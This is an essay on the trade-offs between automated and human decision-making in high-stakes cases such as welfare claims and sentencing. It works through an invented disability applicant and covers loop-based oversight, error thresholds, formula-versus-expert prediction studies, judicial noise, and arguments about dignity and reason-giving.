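# Trade-offs between automation and human agency in high-stakes decisions

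## Automation, human agency and high stakes

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help officials and professionals make them. Courts use it when setting bail, and welfare offices use it when assessing claims. Banks, hospitals, insurers, carmakers and armies use it too. The software may follow a short list of fixed rules or learn its rules from past cases. *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) defines automation as replacing or augmenting human work with tools that can complete tasks by themselves. The definition needs to be wide enough to cover both machines that help a person decide and machines that replace her, because they raise different problems.

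The argument over automation is sharpest for high-stakes decisions, which gravely affect someone's life, liberty, health or livelihood and are often hard to reverse. Automating such a decision can make it faster, cheaper, more consistent and sometimes more accurate. It can also reduce human agency, which is people's ability to make, influence, understand and change the decisions that govern their lives.

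### Four ways to refuse a benefit

Carol Dunn, an invented applicant for a disability benefit, is 54 and packed boxes in a warehouse until her back gave out. The law where she lives grants the benefit to anyone who will be unable to work for the next year. The benefits office refuses her application, and it could have reached that decision in four ways.

An official might read her medical file, phone her doctor, conclude that she could manage a desk job, and sign the refusal.

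In decision support, a machine gives a score or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, the official has the same file on Dunn, but software has also compared her record with those of thousands of earlier applicants and put the chance that she cannot work at 50 percent. The official weighs this score with everything else and refuses her application.

Alternatively, the software issues the refusal itself while an official watches the day's decisions scroll down a screen. He can stop any he dislikes before the letters go out in the evening, but he lets Dunn's through.

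Or the software refuses her, the letter goes out, and nobody in the office ever looks at her case.

When software refuses a claim, the refusal is an automated decision, meaning that a machine determines the outcome, whether or not an official is at the screen. But not every program used to process claims automates a decision in an interesting sense. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because such software does not replace anyone's judgement.

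Engineers describe a person's role in automated decision-making by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the results in bulk. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this spatial metaphor hides more than it reveals, and they propose a causal test instead. If the person is in the loop, no decision is issued without her. If she is on the loop, decisions are issued by default, but she can stop or change them. An older scale of automation treats the move from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a short time to veto" as one more small step, but if the official falls asleep, the first system issues no decisions and the second issues all of them.

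A person over the loop may still be responsible for the refusal that nobody reviewed. The director of Dunn's office chose the cut-off score, decided which cases must go to an official, and reads the figures every quarter. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of control for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Someone writes the rules and the conditions for calling in a human beforehand, inspects the logs afterwards, and revises the rules for the next round. Baum and Laux class this as a form of being on the loop, so usage has not settled. Such control can protect future applicants, but it does little for Dunn if the rules did not send her case to an official, because her letter arrived before the director opened the figures.

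The same person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, picks the route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react.

Having a human in the loop also guarantees less than it seems to. Under the causal test, a compulsory signature makes the official a gate even if she signs two hundred refusals an hour. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. If she signs whatever the software proposes, the software has determined the outcome, and Dunn has received an automated decision even though an official signed it.

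In 2016, Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, lost three of her eight daily hours of state-assisted care, according to The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025). The only explanation was that a nurse's computer had made the decision, "not the nurse, no human being", as Dobbs put it. She went months with missed baths and bad food.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses software to search evidence folders for disability claims and fill in memos that bear on eligibility, but a VA official testified to Congress that a trained employee decides every claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. Whether this amounts to decision support depends on what the employee does with the material. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the US government's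 personnel office (OPM), offers a usable standard for hiring, in which the official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the result. Legal definitions vary, but they usually depend on whether a person carried out a similar review.

### Whose agency

Automation can take agency from one person and give it to another, so it helps to consider separately the agency of the person the decision is about, the person who used to make such decisions, and the public.

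Dunn is the decision subject, the person the office decides about. She has agency here if she can get a hearing, find out why the office refused her, and object. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe autonomy more broadly as self-rule, which is much more than a robot vacuum cleaner's ability to run without a driver. It consists of a person's capacities, the duties of others to respect them, the respect others actually show, her self-respect, and her exercise of those capacities. It also has preconditions, such as money. They add that someone whose disability limits her capacity for self-determination still has a right to take part in governing her own life.

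That account can support automation as well as hearings. A hearing respects Dunn's agency, but so does the benefit, which gives her money to live as she chooses. A machine that paid her correctly within a day might do more for her agency than a courteous official who took nine months.

People notice when an automated decision gives them no chance to argue their case. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports a lab study in which participants read about algorithmic decisions, such as a system turning down an employee for promotion. Participants called the decisions impersonal, and one complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". Their remarks are better evidence of how such decisions feel than of whether anyone could have negotiated with a human manager.

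The official has agency too. She exercises judgement when she notices that a scan is missing from the file, and skill when she knows what the scan would show. She can also act on her conscience by refusing to sign or by telling her superiors that the rule is cruel, though the same freedom lets her bend the rule against an applicant she dislikes. Skill fades without use. Bhorat points to pilots who have trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, and to the risk that clinicians who rely too heavily on automated tools will lose core skills. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of a worse position, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. The man watching refusals scroll past may be in that position.

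The public exercises its agency by setting and changing the rules. A legislature may write the words "unable to work" into law, but somebody else, perhaps a contractor, turns them into a score and a cut-off. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that steps like these, including the choice of a metric and of an acceptable level of risk, are value choices, and that they lack democratic legitimacy when left to whoever builds or certifies the system. But software can also make rules easier to govern, because a programmed rule is easier to put before a court than the private habits of many officials. Orwat and colleagues note the argument that such a rule can serve as evidence of discrimination.

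### What makes the stakes high

Being denied the benefit would harm Dunn severely, because she cannot pay her rent without it. Some of the harm could also be irreversible. If the office corrects itself after a year, it can send her the missing money, but it cannot give back the flat she lost in the meantime. She also depends on this one office, since she cannot take her claim to another. A flaw in the software affects every applicant it assesses, whereas a careless official harms only the people in her own caseload. This is why, as Orwat and colleagues observe, small errors in data can affect large parts of a population.

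Lawmakers use similar criteria. Article 7 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists what regulators must consider before they add a use to the high-risk category. The list includes the intensity of the harm, how many people it could affect, whether they can realistically opt out, the imbalance of power, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

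Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score places a system in one of four levels. Questions about impact account for 52 points, and questions about data account for 55. A system with the worst possible answers about the decision and its impact, and the best possible answers everywhere else, would score 60 points, or about 36 percent, which puts it in Level II, "moderate impact". The level measures how risky a project is to automate, so a system that makes grave decisions can be rated moderate if the rest of the project scores as low-risk.

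### Outcomes, procedures and dignity

If the office decided Dunn's case by drawing lots and happened to reach the right answer, she would clearly have grounds to object to the method, though not to the outcome. Theories of justice differ on the same point, with some focusing on procedure (due process, a right to a remedy) and others on results.

The distinction is hard to draw because a good procedure can be worth having for two reasons. A hearing may bring out facts missing from the file, in which case any other way of finding them would do as well. Or the office may owe Dunn a hearing even if nothing she could say would change the decision. The lottery doesn't separate these reasons, since it would also decide many other people's cases wrongly. Separating them requires a machine that decides at least as well as the official.

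A US task force on AI in Social Security disability decisions seems to have valued human decision making as more than a means to fair results. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report Executive Summary* (2025) lists "Prioritize human decision making" as a separate principle alongside reducing bias and improving fairness, which would hardly be necessary if fairness were the only reason for it.

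The lottery or the machine might offend what is usually called dignity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* distinguishes four broad senses of the word: composure of bearing, integrity in living up to standards, elevated rank (the ordinary English meaning until about 1830–1850), and the unearned worth that all human beings share equally. Arguments about automation mostly concern equal worth, which means that each person matters in her own right and nobody may treat her as a mere object or number. Respecting that worth requires what philosophers call recognition respect, which is giving due weight to the fact that someone is a person when making a decision about her. This differs from esteem, so the office doesn't have to admire Dunn to show it.

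*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) connects dignity with a demand that decision-makers rule out that a person is an exception to a rule before applying it to them, and take more care the more harm the decision could do. A decision-maker can meet this demand and still refuse a person's claim. Orwat and colleagues see a particular danger in full automation because the system usually considers only the data it already has about the person. They concede that data processing turns people into numbers even when humans decide. An official who adds up points on a form may therefore be no better than software in this respect. Orwat and colleagues also concede that nobody had yet worked out criteria for when a system violates dignity.

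The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in 2003, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. She may be right that we could drop the term, since we could still ask whether Dunn got a hearing and reasons. The everyday senses of dignity also don't obviously favour human deciders. Dobbs's missed baths were an indignity because of the outcome, and they would have been one even if a nurse had cut the hours herself.

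### Errors and thresholds

The office has to predict whether an applicant will be able to work, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong prediction that something will happen, and a false negative is a wrong prediction that it will not. If the software predicts inability to work, a false positive means the office pays someone who could have worked, and a false negative means it refuses someone who cannot. The labels depend on what the software predicts, so in a fraud detection system, a false positive is an honest claimant who comes under suspicion.

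Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of all the people with a score of 70 percent, 70 in every 100 turn out to be unable to work. The threshold is the lowest score at which the office pays.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and each gets a score for how likely they are to be unable to work, with 200 people at each of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the number who cannot work in each group, from the lowest score to the highest, is 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180, or 500 in all.

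| Office pays from a score of | People paid | False positives (paid, could work) | False negatives (refused, cannot work) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 800 | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| 50% | 600 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 70% | 400 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 320 | 340 |

Thresholds of 50 and 70 percent each produce 260 errors, so each is right 74 percent of the time. But raising the threshold from 50 to 70 means that 100 more people go without money they need and 100 fewer people who could have worked are paid. Dunn, with her score of 50, gets the benefit at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. The office cannot learn which threshold to choose by studying the data further.

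The office needs a view about how bad each error is. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant cannot work, and suppose that refusing such a person is *c* times as bad as paying someone who could have worked. Refusal then carries an expected harm of *p* × *c*, and payment carries 1 − *p*. Paying does less harm whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If the errors are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, which is Dunn's score, so paying and refusing Dunn carry the same expected harm. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and the office should pay everyone from 30 percent up. That policy is the top row of the table. It has 80 more errors than either the 50 or the 70 percent row, but it is the right choice for anyone who holds that view of the harms.

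Calibration is not enough either. Half of the thousand applicants cannot work, so software that gave every applicant a score of 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Human officials also have thresholds, but they rarely state them, and two officials in the same office may apply different ones. With software, someone has to write the threshold down.

### Four views

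There are four main views of what the office should do with a machine that could decide Dunn's claim. One is that whoever decides more accurately should make the decision, because Dunn loses her home if her claim is wrongly refused, no matter who refuses it. Another is that people owe it to one another to make certain decisions in person, and that a machine cannot meet this obligation however often it is right. Defenders of meaningful human control would let the machine decide, so long as its behaviour tracks the relevant human reasons and someone can trace its results to people who understand it. Those who put contestation and governance first care most that Dunn has the power to challenge the refusal and overturn it if it is wrong, and that the public has the power to change the system that produced it or switch it off.

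## The case for the more accurate decider

People who favor the more accurate decider think the benefits office owes Carol Dunn a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Their view depends on the factual claim that machines sometimes make fewer mistakes than trained people. Researchers began testing that claim almost a century ago.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age, crime and earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success or failure. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who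 would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every parolee.

Experts have failed to predict better than a formula even when they had more information. A 1943 study compared college counsellors' forecasts of students' grades with those from an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

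The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. By 1996 he and Grove had found 136. They counted a lead as a win only if it was about as large as the gap between 60 and 50 percent accuracy. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. Experience made little difference to the experts' accuracy. The eight studies the experts won had nothing obvious in common, so the results didn't indicate which cases to reserve for them.

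The typical advantage is modest, though. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10 percent on average, and *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistics. The evidence that formulas are rarely less accurate than people is stronger than the evidence that they are much more accurate. Even when the two are equally accurate, an office with a fixed budget has a reason to use the formula. Meehl once calculated that reaching a decision through a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

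Dunn might object that she is a person and not a statistic. Grove and Meehl reply by imagining a physician who recommends a risky operation and, when the patient asks how often it works, answers that every patient is unique. Nobody would accept that answer. They do concede that a person belongs to many groups at once, which makes it hard to know which group's rate applies. Dunn is a 54-year-old, a former warehouse worker and someone with a back injury, and each group may have a different rate of recovery. *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* raises the same problem about forecasts of violence, where statistical tools also predict better than clinical opinion. But an official who relies on her experience of "people like this" also has to choose a group, and usually does so without noticing.

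An office that uses both methods has to choose between them when they disagree. If an equation predicts that a candidate will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away.

### Noise

Experts lose to formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the word "noise" for variability in judgements that should be identical. Their newspaper essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* uses a bathroom scale to distinguish noise from bias. The scale is biased if it reads too high on average, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time you step on it.

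The essay's main example is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. At an insurance company, 48 underwriters priced the same risks. Executives expected them to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

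Some judges are harsher than others overall, but a larger source of noise is usually that judges differ in which cases they treat harshly. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study of panels of judges in Norway, Brazil and the United States, which found that a generally stricter judge is often not the stricter one in a particular case. The same judge's sentences also vary with mood, fatigue and even the weather, though Kahneman and his co-authors call these effects modest but detectable.

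Studies that ask judges to sentence from short vignettes may overstate how much judges disagree, because the participants have little reason to concentrate. Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett (2025) avoided this problem by using a Polish judicial exam in which several hundred candidates spend six hours sentencing the same offender from a detailed file, with their careers at stake. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent actual prison and 5 percent a fine. Inattention can't explain this spread, though experienced judges may agree more than candidates do.

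A consistent decider can beat an inconsistent one even if it is biased. Suppose people like Dunn really have a 50 percent chance of being unable to work, and three officials put it at 30, 50 and 70. Statisticians often score estimates by squaring the errors and averaging them, and the result splits neatly:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. The officials are right on average, so their bias is zero, but their errors of 20, 0 and 20 points give a score of about 267. A program that always estimates 40 has a bias of 10 points and no noise, which gives a score of 100. A lower score is better, so the program is much more accurate despite its bias.

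Noise is also easier to demonstrate than bias. If two judges give the same thief a small fine and four months in prison, at least one of them is wrong, even if we don't know the right sentence. But noise can be reduced without handing the decision to a machine. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend guidelines, structured assessments and averaging several people's independent judgements. Some machines are noisy too. A fixed formula gives the same file the same score each time, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next.

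### Judging the output

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) argues that we should evaluate a machine judge by its output, not its method, though many people feel that even a machine with a good record is the wrong sort of thing to be a judge. The paper proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges would work on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would read the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if the panel rated its opinions at least as highly as the average judge's. It would not have to match the best judges, because the courts can't fill every seat with them.

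The panel would judge opinions by how persuasive they are. Volokh chooses this test because experts disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, and he thinks a panellist who is persuaded by an opinion has accepted that its result is right. Findings of fact need a different test, which would use recorded testimony from cases where the testers already know who was lying. A program that kept passing could be promoted, much as a junior lawyer is when the partners stop checking each of her briefs. Volokh would try this first in arbitration between parties who agree to it, and he thinks AI judges in ordinary courts would require constitutional changes.

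In 2019, the machine judge was a thought experiment about software that might never exist. In March 2023, a new version of ChatGPT passed the US uniform bar exam. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who hold judges to the wording of the law, have to welcome machine judges. He imagines a country where elected legislators write the laws, a language model applies them, and people can find out in advance how it would rule. He assumes that AI is already much better at reading legal texts than the median federal judge, so his argument covers only what would follow if that were true.

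Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that passing the test would not be enough. Software might predict perfectly how a good judge would rule, but it would do so from correlations between things like patterns of syntax, and a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right sort of rationale. Volokh anticipates this kind of worry by imagining two machines, Judge Hal, which applies programmed rules of law, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He adds that human judges often can't say with confidence why they believed a witness, and offer the best explanation they can find afterwards.

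That seems right if we only want to know whether the result is sound, but it is less convincing once someone wants to appeal. Suppose Dunn's letter says that she could do a desk job, when the software actually marked her down because of her postcode. She could spend months proving that she can't sit for more than an hour, and her evidence wouldn't address the real reason her claim failed. A human official might also give a false reason, but Dunn's lawyer could at least question him.

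### A right to a better decision

In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a computer program that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. People went back to choosing where to look, and they found far fewer. Huq (2020) cites the case in *A Right to a Human Decision* as one sign of public unease about machine decisions. He thinks the law should respond to flawed machines by demanding better ones, and tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

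Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean more than that scores match how often the outcome occurs. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail for later work. Under such a right, Dunn could not insist that an official decide her case, but she could challenge the office in court for training its software on bad records.

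Huq limits this to decisions that suit prediction. An agency needs many past cases and an outcome it can measure, and the decision must not depend on an ethical judgement. He thinks welfare claims, hiring and predictions about defendants meet these conditions, but much of what courts settle at trial does not.

The administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese supports him in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese argues that if a machine works better in the ways that matter, that is already a case against a right to something worse. But in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) want officials to assess each use separately and adopt software only where it demonstrably improves on what people do now.

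Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, adds an argument from democracy. A legislature that relies on thousands of officials can't be sure that they all pursue its aims, whereas software pursues an objective that its designers have to specify precisely. He also thinks an agency can justify its software by showing that it works. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works, but only has to show that it is accurate. The comparison is a little generous to software, because people agree on what temperature is but disagree about what counts as being unable to work.

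Coglianese worries that an automated state would lack empathy. He proposes keeping people available to listen to claimants and acknowledge their troubles, which leaves open whether those people should also make the decisions.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. If Dunn wins her claim after she has lost her flat, the decision will be correct but too late to keep her in her home. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, makes this argument about courts in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). Many courts have such long backlogs, and cost so much to use, that a large share of people with a good claim never get a judgment. Susskind therefore wants critics to compare online and automated courts with existing courts rather than an ideal one. Coglianese makes a similar point about US agencies, some of which leave people waiting years for a decision.

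### The price of a human decision

People may value a human decision for its own sake, and a defender of accuracy can allow for that. Suppose people decide wrongly at a rate *h* and the machine at a rate *m*, and each error does harm *c*. Let *V* be the value, in each case, of having a person decide, apart from any effect on errors. A human decision then carries an expected harm of *hc* and brings a benefit of *V*, while a machine decision carries an expected harm of *mc*. Keeping the person is worth it only if

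*V* > (*h* − *m*)*c*

If officials get 12 percent of cases wrong and the machine gets 8 percent wrong, keeping the officials means that 400 more people in every 10,000 get the wrong decision. That is worthwhile only if the value of having a person decide each case is more than 4 percent of the harm of an error. Before she applies, Dunn could ask herself whether she would accept an extra 1 in 25 chance of a wrong decision in return for having a person decide.

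If *V* stays the same while *c* rises, the case for the machine gets stronger as the stakes go up. Anyone who wants to keep grave decisions for people therefore has to argue that a human decision is itself worth more when more is at stake, which may well be true. If the machine also spares each applicant some harm from waiting, *V* has to exceed that harm too, even when both deciders are equally accurate.

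The sum requires knowing *h* and *m*, which are often unknown because the decision changes what happens next. A court that jails a defendant never learns what he would have done if released, which is one reason researchers argue over algorithms at bail hearings. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* explains how hard it is to prove a machine more accurate than a judge in any particular area of law, including bail.

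The case also depends on everyone weighing errors in the same way. Suppose the officials' 1,200 errors are 400 wrongful refusals and 800 wrongful payments, while the machine's 800 errors are 600 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the officials do 2,400 units of harm and the machine does 2,600, even though it makes a third fewer errors.

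Finally, *V* has to be something one can trade for accuracy. Few people would give up jury trials because a study found juries four points less accurate than a panel of statisticians. If Dunn has the same kind of right to have a person decide, there may be no number to put on the left-hand side.

### What the machine measures

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation pushes decisions towards whatever is easy to quantify. A law school might train software to pick applicants who will pass the bar exam and find a lucrative job. The software could reject someone who would fail the exam once and then spend a badly paid career defending the poor, though the school might be proud to have taught her. In sentencing, software can estimate the chance of reoffending, but the estimate doesn't determine how much that chance should count.

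Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", or a clinician's rating of something nobody can measure directly. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites several researchers who propose that people choose which information to consider and models combine it. Language models can also read a doctor's letter without anyone first turning it into numbers.

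The harder problem is that the software may predict the wrong thing. The legal test is whether Dunn will be able to work, but the office's records mostly show whether past officials paid people like her. Software trained on those records could become excellent at predicting what officials would decide, including decisions that reflect their bad habits. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable where there is no sound way to measure the outcome, and cites critics who say this of software that rates teachers. The case for accuracy therefore depends on someone having checked that the machine predicts the outcome the legal test concerns.

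### Errors that repeat

A machine's mistakes also tend to fall on the same people. The program gives everyone like Dunn a score of 40 when the correct score is 50. If the office pays people who score 50 or more, two of the three noisy officials would pay her. The program is the better forecaster, but it would never pay her, so applying again would not help. Solove and Matsumi conclude that inconsistency can make bias less harmful.

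In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) grants that algorithms can encode discrimination, either through their inputs or because discrimination has shaped what they predict, but he thinks well-built ones hold great promise for reducing it. Huq replies that people's errors can fall just as unevenly and may be more numerous. He treats this unevenness as a question of equality, separate from accuracy, and warns that it has no tidy solution because different measures of false positives usually can't all be equal across groups at once.

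A repeated error is at least easier to find and correct than a thousand separate ones. An auditor can run invented applicants through the software, spot the missing ten points and fix the score for everybody. But this only helps if somebody runs the audit and the office acts on it. Until then, the program will keep rejecting people like Dunn, and a low overall error rate will hide this.

### Awful humans

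Solove and Matsumi mainly criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which holds that machines should make decisions because humans make them badly. They argue that human bias, tiredness and inconsistency do not make software suited to decisions about people. They compare human and machine deciders to apples and oranges, "not rotten apples to fresh ones". In their view, decisions about people's lives require emotion and moral judgement, which machines lack.

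They are right about the inference, and the studies of noise aren't enough on their own, since they show only that people do badly. Meehl's comparisons are better evidence because they put both deciders to the same task. The office also has to choose somebody or something to decide Dunn's claim, so it has to compare the two, however different they are. Language models can now produce a reasoned weighing of mercy against deterrence, but a better model wouldn't settle whether anyone has given them the authority to do the weighing.

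The objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Solove and Matsumi accept that there can be a correct answer to whether someone committed a crime, but they deny that there is a correct sentence length, because that depends on what punishment is for. If they are right, sentencing has no error rate, and the formula can't be applied to it. They also suggest that inconsistent sentences might reflect society's mixed feelings.

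The inconsistency in the Polish exam is hard to defend as considered disagreement. Uhl says that judges suffer from an "illusion of agreement", so the harshest judge in a district may not know that she is the harshest. If she thinks her colleagues would all do the same, she can hardly be expressing a considered disagreement with them. But a sentencing guideline might remove much of that variation and still let a person pass the sentence.

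## The case for a decision by a person

Under a sentencing guideline, a person still passes the sentence. Some philosophers think this matters even if a machine would have passed the same sentence. They are trying to describe *V*, the value of having a person decide, apart from any effect on errors. Some of them doubt that any gain in accuracy could make up for losing *V*.

### Bearing the moral weight

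In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) considers decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She mostly leaves aside weapons and self-driving cars, where people often have no time to take back control. She grants for the sake of argument that software might be accurate, unbiased and always in agreement with human experts, though she doubts that anyone could build software free of value judgements.

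Her argument starts from recognition respect, an idea she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. People are entitled to it simply because they are human moral agents, so a burglar has as strong a claim to it as a judge.

Susienka thinks recognition requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of a decision that could ruin someone's life. The decision-maker has to appreciate what the decision means for the particular person affected, endorse it as her own judgement, and tell that person. Susienka expects this to be uncomfortable, and thinks we should worry about a judge who can hand down a life sentence and feel nothing.

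Someone who only passes on the software's conclusion doesn't meet this standard. Suppose an official phones Carol Dunn to tell her that the system has found her fit for work, and Dunn asks whether the official agrees. If the official can only answer that the decision isn't up to her, then nobody has taken responsibility for refusing Dunn, even if the refusal is correct.

Susienka's complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the usual complaint that nobody takes the blame for a machine's mistake. It can also apply to an office with no software, because she thinks the weight of a decision can be spread so thinly among people that none of them feels it.

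Susienka argues that a machine can't itself bear the weight of a decision. AI systems are agents in the limited sense that they pursue goals, but they have no self-consciousness or emotions, and they don't share the vulnerability that allows one person to feel compassion for another. In her view, sending everybody before the same AI court would give them the same treatment but wouldn't treat them as equals, because no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal.

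She also objects that software judges people by statistics about others like them, and she claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This claim is the weakest part of her argument, since Grove and Meehl's patient would still want to know how often the operation works. But she doesn't need it, because a judge could look at the statistics and still bear the weight of the sentence.

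### Who owes it, and what they lose

Everyone owes everyone recognition respect, so that duty alone doesn't determine who should decide a case. Susienka finds the answer in people's roles. A doctor has a duty of care to her own patients, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom. If a hospital replaces the doctor's judgement with software, or pushes her hard to follow the software, she stops doing something she owed to a particular patient. Citizens also have duties that come with their role, because together they make grave decisions for their society.

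The official in Dunn's case fits this less well, since she may never have met Dunn. But Dunn can't take her claim anywhere else, and the official has legal authority over Dunn, so their relationship is more like that of a judge and a defendant than two strangers.

Susienka thinks that people who hand over hard decisions may also lose the ability to make them, and come to think they have nothing to add. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and stop believing that their contribution matters.

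Automation could also bring a more practical loss, by giving people fewer occasions to question the law. A judge who has to send a particular man to prison for twenty years has reason to ask whether twenty years is too long. Software could apply the same law just as faithfully without anyone having to face that question. Susienka mentions jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty because they object to the law. Preserving such occasions is a good reason for a society to keep people involved, but a defendant might ask why he should risk a worse decision for this purpose.

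Susienka doubts that having a person check software's decisions is an adequate compromise, because the checkers will feel pressure to agree. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

She concedes, however, that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would let people choose an AI judge if they wanted one, for example after years of biased treatment by human officials. She defends a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. She expects them to concern liberty, health and relationships. She names Huq as an advocate of this right, although he tentatively prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

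### Complying and conforming

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas begins by adopting a "thin" view of the rule of law, on which the case for machine judges looks strongest. On this view, the rule of law consists of formal requirements, such as that laws be public, clear and stable, and that officials decide cases in line with them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller called this last requirement congruence. Noisy judges violate it, so Volokh and Sunstein have reason to hope that software would do better.

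Tasioulas distinguishes complying with a rule from conforming to it. A judge complies if she takes the rule into account and is guided by it. She conforms if her decision is the one the rule requires, whatever led her to it. A driver who stops because the light is red complies with the law, while one whose engine stalls at the line only conforms to it. Volokh is satisfied with a machine that conforms, but Tasioulas thinks compliance matters too, because of what the rule of law is for.

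Tasioulas argues that the rule of law mainly protects rational autonomy, which is people's capacity to step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their judgement. People can only weigh the law among those reasons if they know what it is and officials then apply it. He argues that officials fully respect this capacity only when they use it themselves.

Tasioulas illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves works by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, learns from the patient, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The two could prescribe the same medicine. Both are human, so having a person decide isn't enough to guarantee what Tasioulas values.

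### Reasons, answers and reciprocity

A judge who gives reasons lets the losing side check the decision against the law and challenge it. The reasons also show that she listened. Tasioulas calls this explainability, and he thinks machines can fall short of it in several ways. There may be no explanation, or only one that engineers can follow, or a clear one of the wrong kind. For example, one image classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow. Lex Machina, a program that apparently predicts US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, the rulings might usually match the law, but a company could lose because of who its lawyers were.

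Language models can now write an opinion in plain English, so an intelligible explanation is easier to get. But Tasioulas also requires that the stated reasons actually produced the decision. He compares a justification made up afterwards to "fool's gold". Dunn's desk-job letter would be an example if the real reason was her postcode.

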